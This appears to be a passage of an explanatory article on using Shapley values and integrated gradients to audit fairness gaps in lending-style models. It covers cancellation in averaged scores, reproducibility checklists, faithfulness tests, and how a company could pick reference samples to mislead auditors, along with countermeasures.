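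*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value twice, first to divide an outcome between groups and then to divide each group's part among the features. Looking at the groups separately matters for deciding what to do about a gap, because a breakdown of the gap alone could look the same for two features that affect the groups differently. Suppose income raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its influence narrows the gap but lowers both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence narrows the gap and raises women's rate.

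They also derive a test of whether a feature's contribution differs between groups by more than chance, which is necessary with a sample as small as the five applicants. On census data, most of the five attribution rules they tried indicated that age and weekly hours penalised women and marital status penalised men. The test agreed with repeated resampling of the data and was faster.

One of these rules, the Equal Surplus value, is not batch decomposable. It gives each feature the effect it has alone, plus an equal share of the remainder. For u²v at (1, 2) and (3, 1), no feature has an effect alone, so the separate scores are (1, 1) and (4.5, 4.5). In the batch-summed model, each of the four features gets 2.75, an equal share of the total of 11. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues avoid this by treating each feature as a single player for the whole group. If the outcome averages one term per person,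 the group's scores are then the averages of the individual scores, because the rule is linear when the set of players is fixed.

An auditor can trace a fairness measure to individuals if its formula is a sum with one term per person. The true positive rate, for example, is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay. The model's predictions don't change who would repay, so each person's weight is fixed and the rate can be split into individual contributions. The share of approved applicants who repay can't be split this way, because its denominator, the number approved, depends on everyone's prediction. Shapley values can still divide it among features for the group as a whole.

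### What averages hide

In group B, Dee's income score of −0.4 and Eli's of +0.4 average to zero, although income affected both predictions more than any other feature did. The scores for years in the job average to zero in both groups, yet that feature affected four of the five predictions. An average near zero may therefore mean that a feature had no effect or that its effects cancelled.

Some baselines guarantee this cancellation. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulate an outcome that includes the plain sum of several features, one of which averages 2. With a zero baseline, a perfect model gives that feature an average score of 2. With the average input as the baseline, its score averages zero over the dataset, however strongly it affects individual predictions. A score near zero for the whole dataset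 then gives no information about the feature's importance, though differences between groups remain.

Averaging absolute values keeps different people's positive and negative scores from cancelling out. In the lending example, the mean absolute scores are 0.28 for income, 0.12 for debt and 0.08 for years in the job, compared with signed means of 0.12, −0.04 and 0. The absolute scores show how much each feature mattered, but they no longer add up to any prediction or gap.

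Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, points out that when there are several baselines, signed scores can be averaged over people and baselines in either order, but absolute scores can't. If one applicant's income scores +0.3 against one baseline and −0.3 against another, averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0, while taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.3. Hentschel averages over baselines first so that the summary describes the scores each person received.

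Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, use weights based on the true outcomes. For each feature, they multiply each person's score by the difference between that person's outcome and the average outcome. They then average these products across people and divide by the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes. The results add up to the correlation between predictions and outcomes, a measure of the model's accuracy.

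Suppose Ana, Ben and Eli repay their loans and Cal and Dee do not. The average outcome is 0.6, so Dee's weight is −0.6 and Eli's is 0.4. Multiplying by these weights turns their income scores of −0.4 and +0.4 into +0.24 and +0.16. Both are positive because income moved both predictions in the right direction. Over all five applicants, income contributes 1.35 to the correlation, debt −0.59 and years in the job 0, for a total of 0.76. Years in the job still cancels out because it improved the predictions for Ben and Cal as much as it worsened those for Dee and Eli.

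Debt's negative figure does not mean that the model would be more accurate without debt. Lelièvre and Chen found negative totals in a model that predicted the contrast of an image from brain scans, and suggest that such inputs correct overestimates from other inputs. Eli's debt similarly offsets the large positive score for his income.

The correlation is not a separable sum, because changing one prediction also changes the standard deviation. Lelièvre and Chen compute the individual scores before combining them, so an auditor can still see how much each person contributed. Attributing the correlation in a single call would give different scores.

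Errors can also cancel. Suppose that too few integration points make Ana's scores add up to 0.3 too much and Dee's to 0.3 too little. The batch total is still right, so a completeness check on the batch passes. But in the gap, the errors have weights of 1/3 and −1/2, so they contribute +0.10 and +0.15, and the scores add up to 0.55 instead of the true gap of 0.30. The auditor therefore has to check completeness for each instance, and should look at the largest error as well as the average.

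### Reproducing a score

An auditor who wants to recompute a score needs more than the model and the input. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, which they say is not an agreed standard. It covers most of what an auditor needs for a single explanation but has no item for the model's mode or the composition of the batch.

| What to record | Why it matters | In the checklist? |
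|---|---|---|
| The exact output | Ana's 0.8 is 0.3 above the baseline as a probability, but 1.39 above it as log-odds | Yes |
| Weights used to combine outputs | Sums, means and gaps scale the scores differently | Only as a general note on aggregation |
| The baseline for each instance | It sets what the scores compare | Yes, but for a distribution only its source and sample size |
| Random draws | Sampled scores vary between runs | Yes, as seeds where feasible |
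| Sign, scaling and averaging | Absolute or rescaled scores have different totals | Yes |
| Training or evaluation mode | Some layers mix instances in training mode | No |
| The other instances and their order | They can change the scores or the random draws | No |

The missing items matter in practice because some models, such as those in Lelièvre and Chen's brain studies, contain batch normalisation, and running them in training mode would make each score depend on the other scans in the batch. Recording the whole batch may be difficult when it contains other applicants' private data, but the company can store record numbers instead. A neighbour-swap test can also show whether the other instances affect the scores.

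Baselines need to be described in more detail than the checklist requires. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model whose Shapley values use 1,000 reference records from the training data. They report that the computation is exact, with no sampling error. This is true for those 1,000 records, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. An auditor who knows only the source and number of records can't reproduce the published figures.

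A single baseline is easier to record but hard to choose. Hentschel argues that a baseline should produce a neutral prediction, such as the average outcome. Many inputs may do so, but their average generally does not. For example, if f(u, v) = uv and the neutral prediction is 2, both (1, 2) and (2, 1) qualify, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25. For audits that need one inspectable baseline, he suggests the neutral input closest to the average input, but warns that it may be unlike any real case. In *Integrated Gradients in Finance*, Chen and Chen found that changing the baseline could flip the signs or rankings of scores in models that predict asset returns, and that averaging over several reasonable baselines made the results more stable.

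### Decomposability and faithfulness

Batch decomposability doesn't measure faithfulness, the agreement between the scores and the model's behaviour. A method that gives every feature a score of zero is batch decomposable, because each input gets the same scores in a batch as it does alone. That method would fail a test for completeness.

A method can also fail less obviously, by scoring each feature by its change from the baseline, x(i) − b(i), and ignoring the model. It gives (1, 2) and (3, 1) for the two instances in the running example, whether they are processed alone or in a batch. On photographs with a black baseline, it would return the photographs themselves, which could be mistaken for detailed explanations.

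Guided backpropagation, a published method, has a similar weakness. It alters the backward pass so that each ReLU blocks negative signals, and it should decompose over a batch for the same reason as DeepLIFT. But Sarpong and Commey report that it fails a basic test of faithfulness, because its scores do not change substantially when researchers replace the model's trained weights with random ones. The checklist includes a test of this kind as well as measures of faithfulness and stability, and an auditor needs all of them whether or not the method decomposes.

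Conversely, a method without the property can still explain single instances well, as Integrated Decision Gradients did in its developers' tests.

### When the audited company chooses the sample

An auditor can reproduce every score exactly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the reference sample is misleading. In the lending example, Ana and Eli have the same income score, so if the features act independently, comparing Ana only with Eli would suggest that income played no part in the gap. Comparing her only with Dee would make income look decisive.

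Laberge and colleagues show that a company could exploit this dependence. In their scenario, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone, but for privacy reasons the company supplies full records for only a sample of each group. By choosing the reference records, the company can make a sensitive feature look less important without altering the model or the attribution software. In 46 trials, the median reduction in that feature's score was about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on the other two.

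To check whether the sample was random, the auditor used statistical tests that compared its outputs with the full list of outputs. These tests consistently failed to detect the non-random selection, because two samples with similar outputs can contain people with very different features. Completeness doesn't reveal the selection either, since the scores correctly add up to the gap in the sample.

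An auditor with the full list of outputs could instead choose row numbers at random and ask for those records. She could then run the model on each record and compare the result with the listed output. This would make selection harder, although the company could still tamper with features that barely affect the output.

Another proposal, in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), is to give a supervisory authority independent access to the full dataset, while the auditor sees only the company's sample. The authority can check whether the sample is representative and compute the fairness measure for everyone. The company is liable for an unrepresentative sample as well as for an unfair model.

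*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers an auditor who checks the company's responses against her own records, for which she knows the correct answers. She has to keep these records private, because a company that recognised them could answer them honestly and manipulate the rest. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses private information retrieval, which fetches records without revealing which ones. The number of records the auditor holds strongly affects the chance of detecting manipulation, both in this design and in an ordinary audit. These two safeguards test the model's outputs, so an auditor who uses attributions still has to secure the baselines separately.

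Independent data can also mislead an honest auditor if they come from the wrong population. *P2NIA* (2025) considers a model trained on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and an auditor who has data only from other US states. Whichever state the auditor chose, its population differed enough from California's to bias the fairness estimate considerably.
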